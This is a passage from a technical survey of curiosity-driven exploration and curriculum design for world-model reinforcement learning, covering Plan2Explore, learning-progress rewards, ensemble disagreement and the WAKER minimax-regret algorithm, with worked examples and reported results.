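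A second test, with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, isolates the value of planning ahead. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps. A version with a similar disagreement reward but no imagined rollouts got only about halfway round in that time, and an agent with a prediction-error reward did poorly because the researchers had added noise to the robot's movements. Despite MAX's wide coverage, neither it nor the other methods could use their models to carry out a task in the maze, which Shyam and colleagues attribute partly to errors that accumulate over long plans.

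*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses a simpler measure, the variance of the models' predictions. Each model predicts a single next state instead of a distribution. With enough data on a random transition, every model should converge to the same average outcome, so the variance should fall to zero even though the prediction error does not.

### Plan2Explore

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, combined this variance with a world model that learns from camera images. Their agent, Plan2Explore, explores without any task reward:

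1. The agent acts at random for a few episodes to start the dataset.
2. The world model trains on the dataset. It compresses each image into a compact code and learns to predict later codes from the actions.
3. Five small networks train on the same data. Each takes the current code and an action and predicts the features of the next image. They begin with different random parameters and see the data in different orders.
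4. The exploring policy trains entirely in imagined rollouts from the world model. Its reward at each imagined step is the variance among the five predictions.
5. This policy acts in the real environment, its transitions join the dataset, and the agent returns to step 2.

With $K$ networks (here five) whose predictions are $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ and whose average prediction is $\bar{\mu}$, the reward is

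$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar{\mu}(s,a)\big)^2.$$

Sekar and colleagues derive it from information gain. They assume that every network has the same fixed amount of noise, which makes the second term of the third form a constant. Maximising the gain then means maximising the entropy of the combined prediction, which is greatest when the networks' predictions lie far apart. That entropy has no convenient formula, so they use the variance instead.

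Because the exploring policy trains in imagination, it can plan a many-step route to a place the agent has never seen. Once the agent has been there and the networks have trained on the new data, their predictions agree more closely and the reward for going back falls.

The designer supplies a task's reward function only after exploration ends. This function labels the recorded data, and a new policy trains in imagined rollouts to maximise the reward. In the table below, scores run from 0 to 1,000. The first column covers 20 simulated control tasks after 3.5 million exploration steps and no further real data. The second covers 8 tasks after 1 million exploration steps and 150,000 more on the task itself. The last row is Dreamer, which trains in the same kind of world model but receives the task reward throughout.

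| How the agent collected its data | No further real data | With 150,000 task steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Prediction error in the same world model | 489 | 538 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Dreamer, with the task reward | 695 | 700 |

Sekar and colleagues write that their agent almost matches Dreamer. On average it reached 81% of Dreamer's score without task data and 92% with a little. It was far behind on some tasks, such as walking with a four-legged body, where it scored 183 against Dreamer's 921. Random data gave a better score than their agent's on 4 of the 20 tasks, and the prediction-error reward did on 8. Each result comes from only three runs. The physics simulator is deterministic, so these tasks contain no noisy television and did not test the prediction-error reward under the conditions in which it fails badly.

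Another of their tests shows the drawback of collecting data for only one task. They trained Dreamer to make a two-legged cheetah run forward, then used its data to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These policies did no better than policies trained on random data. Plan2Explore's data was good enough to train policies for all four tasks. Rigter and colleagues use a similar estimate of model error to choose between whole environments.

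### Learning progress

Learning progress is the rate at which the model's error falls. In a second paper from 1991, Schmidhuber proposed to reward the improvement of the model instead of its error. In the one-step version that Bhaskara and Wang describe, the reward is the error on a transition before the model trains on it minus the error afterwards:

$$r = e(s,a\mid\theta_t) - e(s,a\mid\theta_{t+1}),$$

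where $e$ is the prediction error and $\theta_t$ the model's parameters at time $t$. A region that the model has already learned offers no further improvement, and neither does a region of pure noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) calls the idea the first proposed solution to the noisy-TV problem.

The practical difficulty is choosing which two versions of the model to compare. If they are too close together, the difference is mostly noise, and the agent may give up on a region that is hard but learnable. Comparing versions that are further apart means storing many old copies of the network. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, keep one old model, whose parameters are a running average of past ones:

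$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\theta_{\text{old}} + 0.0005\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

The reward is the old model's error minus the new model's error. The old model is an average over roughly the last 2,000 updates, but it requires storing only one extra model.

A virtual agent sat at the centre of a room with four quadrants and could only turn its head, seeing one quadrant at a time. The quadrants held a motionless ball, a ball that moved back and forth, a ball that moved at random, and something livelier, such as a chase or a game of peekaboo. Across eight versions of the lively behaviour, the progress reward needed the least data on seven and ended with the lowest error on six. The other methods included ensemble disagreement and Random Network Distillation, which rewards inputs on which a network fails to imitate a second, fixed random network. But the plots average only the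 best five of ten runs, which hides how often each method fails.

Bhaskara and Wang treat prediction error and one-step learning progress as versions of the same reward, which is the model's current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain once training is complete. Setting that estimate to zero gives prediction error, and setting it to the error after one update gives one-step learning progress. Their own method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the remaining error for each state and action.

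The test environment is a grid of 900 cells, each of which shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern, and in the other half the pattern is random on every visit. The agent starts at the edge of the random half and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
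|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| Random Network Distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate of the floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true floor | 1.74 |

A model that predicts mid-grey for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the agent with the prediction-error reward taught its model nothing about the learnable half. One-step progress did worse than random actions because the error after a single update is a poor estimate of the lowest error the model can reach. Random actions do well here partly because the grid has no walls, so the agent soon drifts into the learnable half. The comparison leaves out ensembles, and Bhaskara and Wang say the method's behaviour in high-dimensional environments is still unknown.

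### A case with three rooms

A small calculation shows how the four rewards differ. Three rooms each contain a lamp that is on or off when the agent enters. In the known room the lamp is always on, and the agent has seen this 98 times. In the new room the lamp is also always on, but the agent has never been there. In the random room the lamp is on half the time, and the agent has found it on in 49 of 98 visits. The model estimates each lamp's chance of being on with the rule from the two-route example, $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$, where $s$ is the number of visits with the lamp on and $f$ the number with it off. The estimate is 0.99 for the known room and 0.5 for each of the other two.

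Prediction error here is the surprise in bits, $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave to the outcome. Disagreement is the variance among models drawn from the agent's beliefs. The table gives the reward for the next visit if the agent finds the lamp on.

| Reward | Known room | New room | Random room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (bits) | 0.014 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.006 | 0.279 | 0.007 |
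| Disagreement (variance) | 0.0001 | 0.0833 | 0.0025 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0.0001 | 0.415 | 0.014 |

Prediction error cannot distinguish the new room from the random one. If the agent tries the new room first, its surprise there drops to 0.58 bits after one visit, and it moves to the random room and stays there. The other three rewards are much higher for the new room. An agent that follows information gain stays in the new room for about 80 visits, by which time every room offers less than 0.01 bits.

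Learning progress in the random room is small but positive. The model shifts slightly towards the outcome it has just seen, so its error on that outcome falls. Its average error on new outcomes would rise a little, because its estimate of 0.5 was already exact. A network trained with large steps would show more of this false progress.

Learning progress also differs from information gain and disagreement, the two rewards above it in the table, because the agent can compute it only for rooms it has already visited. But no reward lets the agent distinguish a learnable room from a random one before the first visit. If the agent had entered neither, information gain would be 0.279 bits for both, and the agent would have to spend some time in the random room to find out that it is random.

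### When the ensemble is wrong together

In the lamp calculation, each model's prediction for one room is independent of its predictions for the others. Neural networks share parameters across states, so what they learn in one room affects their predictions in other rooms. Suppose five networks are trained on many rooms with the lamp on, and all five predict "on" for the new room, where the lamp is always off. Their disagreement is near zero, so it does not steer the exploring policy there, and no data arrive to correct them.

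*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* treats this kind of generalisation as an advantage, since models that agree about explored states should also agree about similar unexplored ones, which saves the agent from visiting every near-copy of a familiar place. But whenever two places look alike and behave differently, it creates a blind spot, a region where the model is wrong and the loop gathers no data that would reveal the error. The networks differ because they start from different parameters and train on the data in different orders, but nothing guarantees that their predictions differ where they are wrong.

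A misspecified model produces shared errors even in places the agent visits. In the floor-crossing example, five straight-line models fitted to samples of the same crossings would all make nearly the same wrong prediction at high speed, so their disagreement would be almost zero even though their error was large. Prediction error would reveal this problem, but it would also reward the robot for repeating crossings that cannot fix it. Subtracting the critic's floor would hide the problem, because the floor includes any error that this network cannot reduce. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of a limited model, and I agree when the goal is choosing data. To judge whether the model class is adequate, a designer also needs the raw error.

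Ensembles can also fail in the opposite direction, by continuing to disagree about noise. Disagreement vanishes on noise if all the networks converge to the same average prediction. Kim, Sano and colleagues found that they do not for complex targets, so some disagreement remains on random transitions and the agent keeps watching them. In the lamp example, 98 visits were enough to bring the variance down to 0.0025, but a large network that predicts images may need far more.

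### Novelty that exists only in imagination

An exploring policy trained in imagined rollouts can exploit the world model just as a task policy can. Its reward is disagreement, which tends to be highest where the model has no data, including in states that cannot occur. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can reach through a wall, the policy gets a high reward for reaching into the imagined space behind the wall. The real robot hits the wall instead. As with other optimistic errors, the new transitions usually correct the model, but a round of data collection is wasted.

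Repeated counting is harder to avoid. The ensemble is fixed during each round of policy training, so an imagined visit doesn't lower the disagreement, and the policy can be rewarded for the same novelty repeatedly. In the lamp example, ten imagined visits to the new room would earn ten times 0.279, or 2.8 bits, while ten real visits would yield about 1.2 bits in expectation because each one leaves less to learn. Shyam and colleagues observed this effect on their chain, where the agent planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones. MAX limits the problem by refitting the models and replanning often, which takes a lot of computation.

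### Novelty that no task needs

An agent rewarded only for novelty can spend years in a large building learning how every drawer opens. According to the regret identity, the model needs to be accurate on the states the best policy would visit, but a pure novelty reward gives those states no priority. This may partly explain Plan2Explore's low scores on the harder tasks, since its exploring policy has no information about which movements the tasks will require.

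The usual remedy is to reward both novelty and the task, as VIME does with $\eta$. *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) does this in a loop with an ensemble of models. At every step, a planner looks 20 steps ahead, chooses the plan with the highest sum of expected task reward and weighted information gain, and carries out only its first action. After each episode, the ensemble trains on all the data so far. The weight on information gain is hard to choose when the task reward is rare, because the agent must explore for a long time before it has any reward to balance against novelty. It is also hard to choose when the designer wants one world model for many future tasks, as in the cheetah experiment.

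### Uncertainty in video generators

Most of these tests used compact models and simulated environments with simple visuals. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, tried an uncertainty-based rule on a 28-million-parameter world model that generates video. The model takes a scene and an action, such as pushing a block across a table, and produces a video of the result. A planner then favours actions whose videos show good outcomes.

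In one experiment, researchers trained a world model on simulated tabletop clips, 99.5% of which showed a default action. The model's decisions were poor, with a regret of 0.73 on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. They then collected 300 new clips under each of several collection rules and retrained the model.

| Where the new clips come from | Regret after retraining |
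|---|---|
| Actions the planner would choose | 0.41 |
| The policy that recorded the original clips | 0.38 |
| Actions where the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| Actions the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| Actions that the training data lack | 0.30 |

Collecting data where the model was most uncertain worked no better than recording more of the same. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues explain that a generative model can be confident where it has no data, which is another form of the shared-error problem. Their own rule, in the last row, uses coverage instead of the model's uncertainty. It estimates how many clips each action needs to reach a minimum share, and fills the largest gaps first. Equal collection did almost as well in this test because nearly every action lacked data, but it fell behind when the researchers had to divide the clips between scenes with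 good and poor coverage.

The rule depends on having few enough actions to count. The planner in their set-up also chooses one action for the whole video, so there is no exploration policy to train in imagination and no long route to an unfamiliar place. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a row from camera images cannot count its situations this way, and can hardly avoid relying on some estimate of the model's uncertainty.

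The same researchers have some evidence that an ensemble gives a useful estimate even with video. The closest rival to their method for choosing actions trained ten video models and scored each action cautiously, by a lower bound on the ensemble's predictions. Across four sets of tasks with poor coverage, its regret was 0.43, compared with 0.39 for their full method. However, the ensemble was used to choose actions, not training data, and it required ten world models instead of one.

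## Choosing which environments to explore: minimax-regret curricula

The exploration rewards in the last section steer an agent within one environment, but a designer often has many to choose from. A simulator can generate any number of terrains, and a delivery robot could work in any of twenty buildings. Each episode collects data in one environment, so the choice affects where the world model becomes accurate. The usual default, domain randomisation, picks environments uniformly at random. It gives easy and hard environments the same amount of data, although the hard ones may need far more.

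Rigter and colleagues proposed WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness), an algorithm that sends the agent more often to the environments where the world model's estimated error is largest. A rule like this, which decides what an agent trains on and when, is called a curriculum.

### Minimax regret

Let $\theta$ stand for the free parameters of an environment, such as the steepness of the ground or the number of blocks in a room. These can differ between episodes but stay fixed within one. The agent may not observe them directly, but it can often infer them from what it sees. Each value of $\theta$ gives an environment with its own transition probabilities, and the designer wants an agent that does well in all of them.

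There are several ways to define that goal. Suppose a delivery robot works on floors that may be dry or wet and can follow one of three policies.

| Policy | Return, dry floor | Return, wet floor | Average | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Medium | 15 | 8 | 11.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Slow | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 8 |

A policy's regret on each floor is the gap between its return and the best possible return, which is 20 on the dry floor and 10 on the wet one. The fast policy has the highest average return, and the slow one has the highest worst-case return. Minimax regret, a criterion that Leonard Savage set out in 1951, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is the medium one.

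Regret is also useful when some environments are unsolvable. If a locked door makes delivery impossible on one floor, every policy gets 0 there, so the worst-case return is 0 for all of them and can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. Regret on that floor is also 0 for every policy, so comparing policies by their worst-case regret depends only on the other floors.

Ordinary minimax regret requires a known task. Rigter and colleagues work in the reward-free setting, in which, as with Plan2Explore, the agent gathers all its data before anyone specifies a task. They therefore take the largest regret over tasks as well as over environments. With $R$ for the reward function that defines a task, they want the world model $\hat{P}$ that achieves

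$$\min_{\hat{P}}\;\max_{\theta,\,R}\;\Big[J_{\theta,R}(\pi^*_{\theta,R}) - J_{\theta,R}(\hat{\pi}_{\theta,R})\Big],$$

where $J_{\theta,R}$ is the real return in environment $\theta$ on task $R$, $\pi^*_{\theta,R}$ is the best policy there, and $\hat{\pi}_{\theta,R}$ is the best policy in the world model.

### Removing the unknown task

Nobody can compute this quantity during data collection because the tasks don't exist yet, so the derivation replaces it with one that doesn't involve tasks. Let $\varepsilon_\theta(\pi)$ be the model's average error in environment $\theta$ over the states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits when it acts in the model, where error is the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions.

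As in the first section, regret is at most the gap between real and modelled return for the truly best policy plus the same gap for the model's best policy. The simulation lemma bounds each gap. In Rigter and colleagues' version, this gives

$$J_{\theta,R}(\pi^*_{\theta,R}) - J_{\theta,R}(\hat{\pi}_{\theta,R}) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\varepsilon_\theta(\pi^*_{\theta,R}) + \varepsilon_\theta(\hat{\pi}_{\theta,R})\Big].$$

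Both policies depend on the unknown reward function. But neither can run into more error, on average, than a policy that looks for error on purpose,

$$\pi^{\text{expl}}_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \varepsilon_\theta(\pi).$$

Putting this exploring policy in place of both gives a bound that holds for every task:

$$J_{\theta,R}(\pi^*_{\theta,R}) - J_{\theta,R}(\hat{\pi}_{\theta,R}) \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\varepsilon_\theta(\pi^{\text{expl}}_\theta) \quad \text{for all } R.$$

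The right-hand side no longer contains $R$. Taking the maximum over $\theta$ on both sides shows that the largest regret, over all environments and tasks, is at most a constant times the largest model error over environments. The loop should therefore collect data that lowers this largest model error.

In theory, this addresses the weakness that lets a loop settle on a wrong model, which is that the loop need not collect data where the best policy would go. The model's error under the exploring policy is an upper bound on its error under every policy, including the best one. The drawback is that the model must also be accurate for behaviour that no sensible task requires.

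The error is averaged over states the policy visits in the model, so if the model wrongly treats a door as locked, the average leaves out the part of the building behind it. The mistake can still be found, because the prediction about the door is itself an error and the exploring policy can go to the door and push it repeatedly.

Rigter and colleagues call the two problems equivalent in their introduction, but they derive only that a small error guarantees a small regret. A large error need not cause any regret. Suppose a robot starts each day in a lobby where a lamp is red or green with equal probability, whatever the robot does, and the model gives green a 90% chance. The total variation distance is 0.4, but since the robot can't affect the lamp, the wrong odds never change which action is best, and the model's policy can still be optimal for every task.

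### Assumptions, and the size of the bound

The derivation rests on two assumptions. One is that training can find the best policy in the world model for any task and any environment. Rigter and colleagues justify this by arguing that the model supplies unlimited imagined data. If the policy falls short of the best return in the model by some amount, the bound grows by only that amount.

The other assumption matters more. Rigter and colleagues assume that the latent state keeps enough information for some rule over latent states to reproduce every policy's real return, on every task and in every environment. The latent state is the compact code into which the model compresses past observations and actions. If the compression discards the colour of blocks, no such rule exists for a task that involves sorting by colour. The error term wouldn't reflect this loss, because it compares predictions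 only within the latent space. In the reward-free setting, the designer can't check that the code keeps the information the tasks will need, because the tasks are still unknown.

Some evidence suggests that real models don't meet this assumption. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested whether a simple readout could recover a task quantity from DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, which WAKER uses. The readout worked at all four training checkpoints when given the probabilities that the model assigned to its latent codes. It failed at all four when given the sampled codes and recurrent memory that a Dreamer policy acts on, whether separately or together. A more powerful readout might have succeeded, so the test doesn't refute the assumption.

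Even if both assumptions hold, the bound is very loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 39,600, but regret can't exceed 100, the highest possible return, so the bound is informative only if the error is below about 0.0025. With an error of 0.001, the bound is still 39.6. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 360, the highest return is 10, and the threshold rises to about 0.028.

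If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a version of the lemma with half the constant applies, which raises the threshold at $\gamma = 0.99$ to about 0.005. Applying Lobel and Parr's tighter bound to both gaps raises it to about 0.01, but their bound requires the error to stay under that limit in every state, not just on average. A network that predicts high-dimensional codes from images is unlikely to be this accurate, and Rigter and colleagues couldn't measure the total variation error because the true latent dynamics are unknown. The bound gives a reason to reduce the largest error, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for any policy that the method produces.

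### How WAKER works

WAKER keeps an error buffer, a table with one error estimate for each environment the agent has visited. Each pass of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. With probability 0.2, it picks an environment by domain randomisation. Otherwise it draws one from the error buffer, favouring those with high scores.
2. An exploring policy, by default Plan2Explore, acts in that environment for one episode, and the real transitions join the dataset.
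3. The world model trains on the dataset.
4. Starting from real recorded states, the exploring policy generates imagined rollouts of 15 steps. The algorithm knows which environment each starting state came from, so it treats the rollout as a sample of that environment.
5. Ten networks predict the next latent state at each imagined step. Their disagreement, averaged over the rollout, updates that environment's entry in the buffer. The same rollouts train the exploring policy.

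Draws from the buffer follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of an environment rises exponentially with its score:

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde{\delta}_\theta}{\eta}\right),$$

where $\tilde{\delta}_\theta$ is the normalised score and $\eta$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the top few environments, and a high one brings them close to uniform.

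The score has two versions. WAKER-M uses the magnitude of the error estimate, standardized across all environments. At its temperature of 1, an environment one standard deviation above the mean is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one that far below it. WAKER-R uses the rate at which the estimate falls, measured over intervals of 10,000 real steps, which is a form of learning progress for whole environments. The derivation supports WAKER-M because it concerns the largest error. WAKER-R should better handle an environment where disagreement never falls, however much data is collected.

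In the experiments, the two versions produced different curricula. For a walking robot, WAKER-M began to favour rough ground after 0.3 million steps. WAKER-R sampled all terrains about equally for 2 million steps and then moved to rough ground, presumably once the error on smooth ground had stopped falling.

The algorithm departs from the theory by using ensemble disagreement instead of total variation distance and by training one exploring policy for all environments instead of one for each. Choosing environments at random in 20% of episodes partly makes up for this. Environments outside the buffer have no score, so only a random pick can bring them in. Random picks also provide some data from environments whose scores are too low because all ten networks make the same mistake.

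### What the experiments found

Rigter and colleagues tested WAKER in four simulated domains, with images of 64 by 64 pixels as input. In Terrain Walker and Terrain Hopper, a legged robot moves over generated ground, and two parameters set the height and spacing of the bumps. In Clean Up and Car Clean Up, a robot pushes coloured blocks around an arena, and the parameters set the arena's size and the number and colours of the blocks. The agent had no access to any of the 14 tasks while it gathered data.

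Each training run took six days on one GPU and collected 7.4 or 8.2 million real steps. The researchers then trained a policy for each task inside the final world model and tested it on 100 random environments. They reported the mean score of the worst 10 runs, averaged over five random seeds, because they couldn't measure regret without knowing the best possible return in each environment. The table shows one task from each domain. Block scores are the fraction of blocks in the right place, and terrain scores run up to 1,000.

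| How the algorithm chose environments | Clean Up, sorting | Car Clean Up, sorting | Walker, walking | Hopper, hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAKER-M | 0.711 | 0.894 | 818 | 342 |
| WAKER-R | 0.643 | 0.815 | 805 | 301 |
| Uniformly at random | 0.397 | 0.665 | 749 | 279 |
| Gradually widening range | 0.426 | 0.641 | 741 | 268 |
| Mostly complex ones, selected by hand | 0.482 | 0.624 | 792 | 346 |
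| Only the hardest one | 0.240 | 0.041 | 543 | 223 |

WAKER-M scored higher than uniform sampling on 13 of the 14 tasks. The exception was standing still with the hopper, where WAKER-M scored 640 and uniform sampling scored 662. The gains were large for the block tasks and modest for the terrain tasks, where they were often about as large as the spread between seeds.

Training only on the hardest environment gave the lowest score in every column. The largest error is taken over all environments, including easy ones, and this model had never seen a small arena. The hand-made mixture spent 80% of its episodes on the most complex environments. It matched WAKER on terrain but did much worse on blocks, even though designing it required domain expertise.

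The exploration policy mattered more than the choice of environment. When the agent explored with random actions, it scored 0.007 on Clean Up sorting with WAKER-M and 0.000 with uniform sampling, far below the 0.397 that Plan2Explore reached with uniform sampling. Random actions also failed to produce a working policy for the hopper under any choice of environments. They did better on Car Clean Up than on Clean Up sorting, scoring 0.433 with WAKER-M and 0.337 with uniform sampling.

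Most of WAKER's advantage came from the hard cases. The average Clean Up sorting score over all 100 test environments was 0.973 with WAKER-M and 0.929 with uniform sampling. The difference in the worst 10 runs accounts for about 70% of that gap.

The Clean Up results also depend on how the researchers defined "uniform". They drew the arena's size from 0 to 4 and then the number of blocks from 0 to that size, so 46% of arenas contain no blocks and only 4% contain four. An empty arena counts as tidy, and an agent that explores it collects no data about pushing. Uniform sampling therefore ran almost half its episodes in empty arenas, and part of WAKER's large gain on these tasks comes from avoiding them. On terrain, where no setting is empty, the gains were smaller.

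The researchers chose the temperature from three candidates using the worst-10 score on Clean Up sorting, so the gain from 0.397 to 0.711 is on the task they tuned on. They kept that temperature for the other domains, so the improvement on Car Clean Up, from 0.665 to 0.894, is better evidence, although the two domains share the same arenas.

Another test used environments outside the training range. With one more block than in training, the average score over the three Clean Up tasks was 0.530 for WAKER-M and 0.329 for uniform sampling. On steeper ground than in training, WAKER-M beat uniform sampling 660 to 603 with the walker and 322 to 260 with the hopper. On stairs, the hopper did slightly worse with WAKER-M, at 398 against 404. Training only on the hardest environment did quite well with an extra block (0.475) and on the steeper ground, both of which resemble that environment.

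Rigter and colleagues also checked whether the gains came from a better model. Models trained with WAKER generally had lower image prediction error on the worst 10% of trajectories, much lower in the block domains and slightly lower on terrain. The policy scores follow the same pattern, which supports the researchers' explanation that lower worst-case error leads to more robust policies.

### Curricula that estimate regret directly

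WAKER avoids estimating regret because the task is unknown. When the task is known, most methods for unsupervised environment design, which generates training environments automatically, try to train the agent where its regret is high. Computing exact regret requires the best policy for each environment, so these methods use substitutes. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which outcomes exceed the predictions of the agent's value network, which estimates future return. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the value network's estimate from the highest return the agent has achieved in an environment.

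Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, showed that these substitutes are poor. Using an agent trained to drive a simulated robot through mazes, they collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate $p$ and with the level's learnability, $p(1-p)$, which is highest for levels the agent solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that it also gave high scores to mazes the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network is the cause, because the robot sees only a small part of the maze, which makes its expected return hard to estimate.

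Regret itself worked better than the estimates of it as a criterion for choosing levels. An oracle ranked only solvable levels by failure rate, which is close to true regret on those levels. It performed as well as the paper's own method, which trains on the most learnable levels. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the oracle did badly because it kept choosing impossible ones.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted the learnability score because of Rutherford and colleagues' findings. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. They propose a different estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, which they report outperforms the existing ones.

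WAKER trains its exploring policy with a value network but scores environments by ensemble disagreement, so its scores don't have the fault that Rutherford and colleagues found. For WAKER, the counterpart of an impossible level is an environment whose error can't be reduced. As the last section noted, ensembles may keep disagreeing about noise when the targets are complex. WAKER-M would keep returning to an environment full of such noise, just as the oracle kept returning to unsolvable mazes. WAKER-R is designed to stop favoring such an environment, but Rigter and colleagues' domains didn't contain one, so WAKER-M's better results there don't show which version is safer.

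Learnability can't replace WAKER's score because it is computed from a success rate, which requires a task. Measuring it also takes many environment steps. With Rutherford and colleagues' default settings, each refresh of the curriculum runs the policy for 2,000 steps on each of 5,000 random levels, and those 10 million steps are more than WAKER used in any complete training run. Their simulators were fast enough for this to add little time, but real transitions on a robot take far longer to collect. If the loop measured success in the world model instead, the model's errors would carry over into the scores.

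Rutherford and colleagues' test procedure would improve the evaluation of WAKER. Rigter and colleagues ran each policy once per environment and averaged the 10 lowest scores, so a low score could reflect a hard environment or bad luck. Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 solvable levels, ran 10 episodes on each, and found the levels where the policy scored worst. They then ran the policy again on those levels to get the reported score. This second run removes the bias from selecting unlucky results.

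### Later curricula for world models

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) put a regret-style curriculum inside the world model in *Imagined Autocurricula*. They trained a model on fixed recordings from seven video games with procedurally generated levels, then froze it. Half the time, the agent trains on a new imagined episode with a random starting state and length. Otherwise it replays a starting state from a buffer, favouring those where outcomes most exceeded its expectations. They report considerably better performance on unseen levels than earlier methods that learn from fixed data.

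This curriculum determines what the policy practises, while WAKER's determines what real data the model receives. If the model is wrong, this curriculum would favour episodes that went unexpectedly well only because the policy exploited the model's errors. The model is frozen, so it receives no new data to correct those errors.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng et al., 2026) builds more directly on WAKER. The agent first explores every environment, then repeatedly collects more data in the one with the highest current score. The score adds the model's error in predicting rewards to the ensemble's disagreement, so the method isn't reward-free. Always choosing the highest score, instead of drawing environments at random as WAKER does, requires a list of environments short enough to explore in full at the start. Replacing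 this curriculum with a random order reduced performance on new tasks more than on single tasks. This is consistent with WAKER's results, where the choice of environment mattered most for hard and unfamiliar cases.

### Can disagreement rank environments?

WAKER-M needs the ensemble to rank environments correctly, but it doesn't need accurate error sizes, since normalisation removes any overall scale. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found roughly this pattern of useful rankings and inaccurate sizes in a published world model for robots. On ten recorded episodes, the ensemble's disagreement was smaller than the actual error at both one and 100 steps ahead. At 100 steps, it still ranked errors better than a simple count of how many steps ahead each prediction was. The model was trained on these episodes, so the test doesn't show how well the ranking holds up in unfamiliar environments.

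Vakalis found less encouraging results when she compared the disagreement among five world models with their actual errors on a simulated running task. The rank correlation was 0.678 for states and actions typical of a policy that performs the task, but only 0.027 for random actions. An exploring policy seeks unfamiliar states, so its rollouts may fall where disagreement is least reliable as a guide to error. However, WAKER retrains its ensemble on the new data after each episode, while the models in this test were fixed.

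Vakalis also tried to improve the ranking by adding a measure of distance from the training data. This helped in the model family she developed it on. In two other families, disagreement alone had correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 with the error, and adding the distance measure lowered both correlations slightly. She recommends using disagreement alone by default and checking any correction on new models before relying on it.

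Disagreement scores can be hard to compare across very different environments. Rigter and colleagues trained one world model on both Clean Up and Terrain Walker, and found that disagreement values were on different scales in the two domains. They had to normalise the scores within each domain before combining them, so that differences in scale would not distort the comparison of errors. WAKER-M then scored 539 on walking, against 499 for uniform sampling. Its sorting score fell to 0.348, about half of what it reached with a model trained on Clean Up alone, though the two domains now shared 8 million steps. A designer who mixes many kinds of environment would have to decide which ones to normalise together, and the theory doesn't cover that choice.

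*World Action Verifier* (2026) offers an alternative to disagreement. It selects training data using an inverse model, which infers an action from the states before and after it. With a budget of 200 samples, this gave lower prediction error on six tasks than selection by uncertainty, learning progress or novelty. The comparison covered only the selection of individual samples, and nobody seems to have tried the method for choosing between environments.

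### Parameters that someone has to supply

WAKER assumes that a designer has listed the ways in which environments can differ and can set them at will. The experiments used two or three parameters and a simulator that applied any setting instantly. The curriculum can't discover kinds of variation that aren't on the list. If no parameter controls lighting, the model may be wrong about dark rooms however the algorithm samples the other parameters. Feng and colleagues' environments also depend on hand design. The researchers placed two cubes of different weights on the table to let the agent discover that objects have mass.

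WAKER stores a separate error estimate for every setting it has tried. When settings have many parameters, the 20% of episodes that use random settings will rarely be close to any particular combination. Rigter and colleagues plan to replace the stored estimates with a learned function that estimates the error for settings the agent hasn't tried. That function would also be trained on data that its own predictions helped to select.

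All the domains were simulated, and a physical robot can't switch buildings after every episode. A curriculum for real robots would probably have to choose environments in batches, using older error estimates. *PlayWorld* (2026), which trains a video world model on data from a real robot arm, rejected using the model's uncertainty to guide exploration, on the grounds that the signal can be unstable while the robot is moving, the model needs frequent updates to keep the signal current, and drift makes the robot harder to monitor and keep safe. It instead gave an existing robot policy a wide range of instructions to produce varied behaviour.

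## How the world model is refitted: which data, which errors

After each round of data collection, the designer has to decide how heavily to weight the new data relative to older data, and which of the model's errors the refit should reduce first. Both choices affect where the next world model is accurate, and so what the next policy learns.

### Replacing, accumulating and mixing

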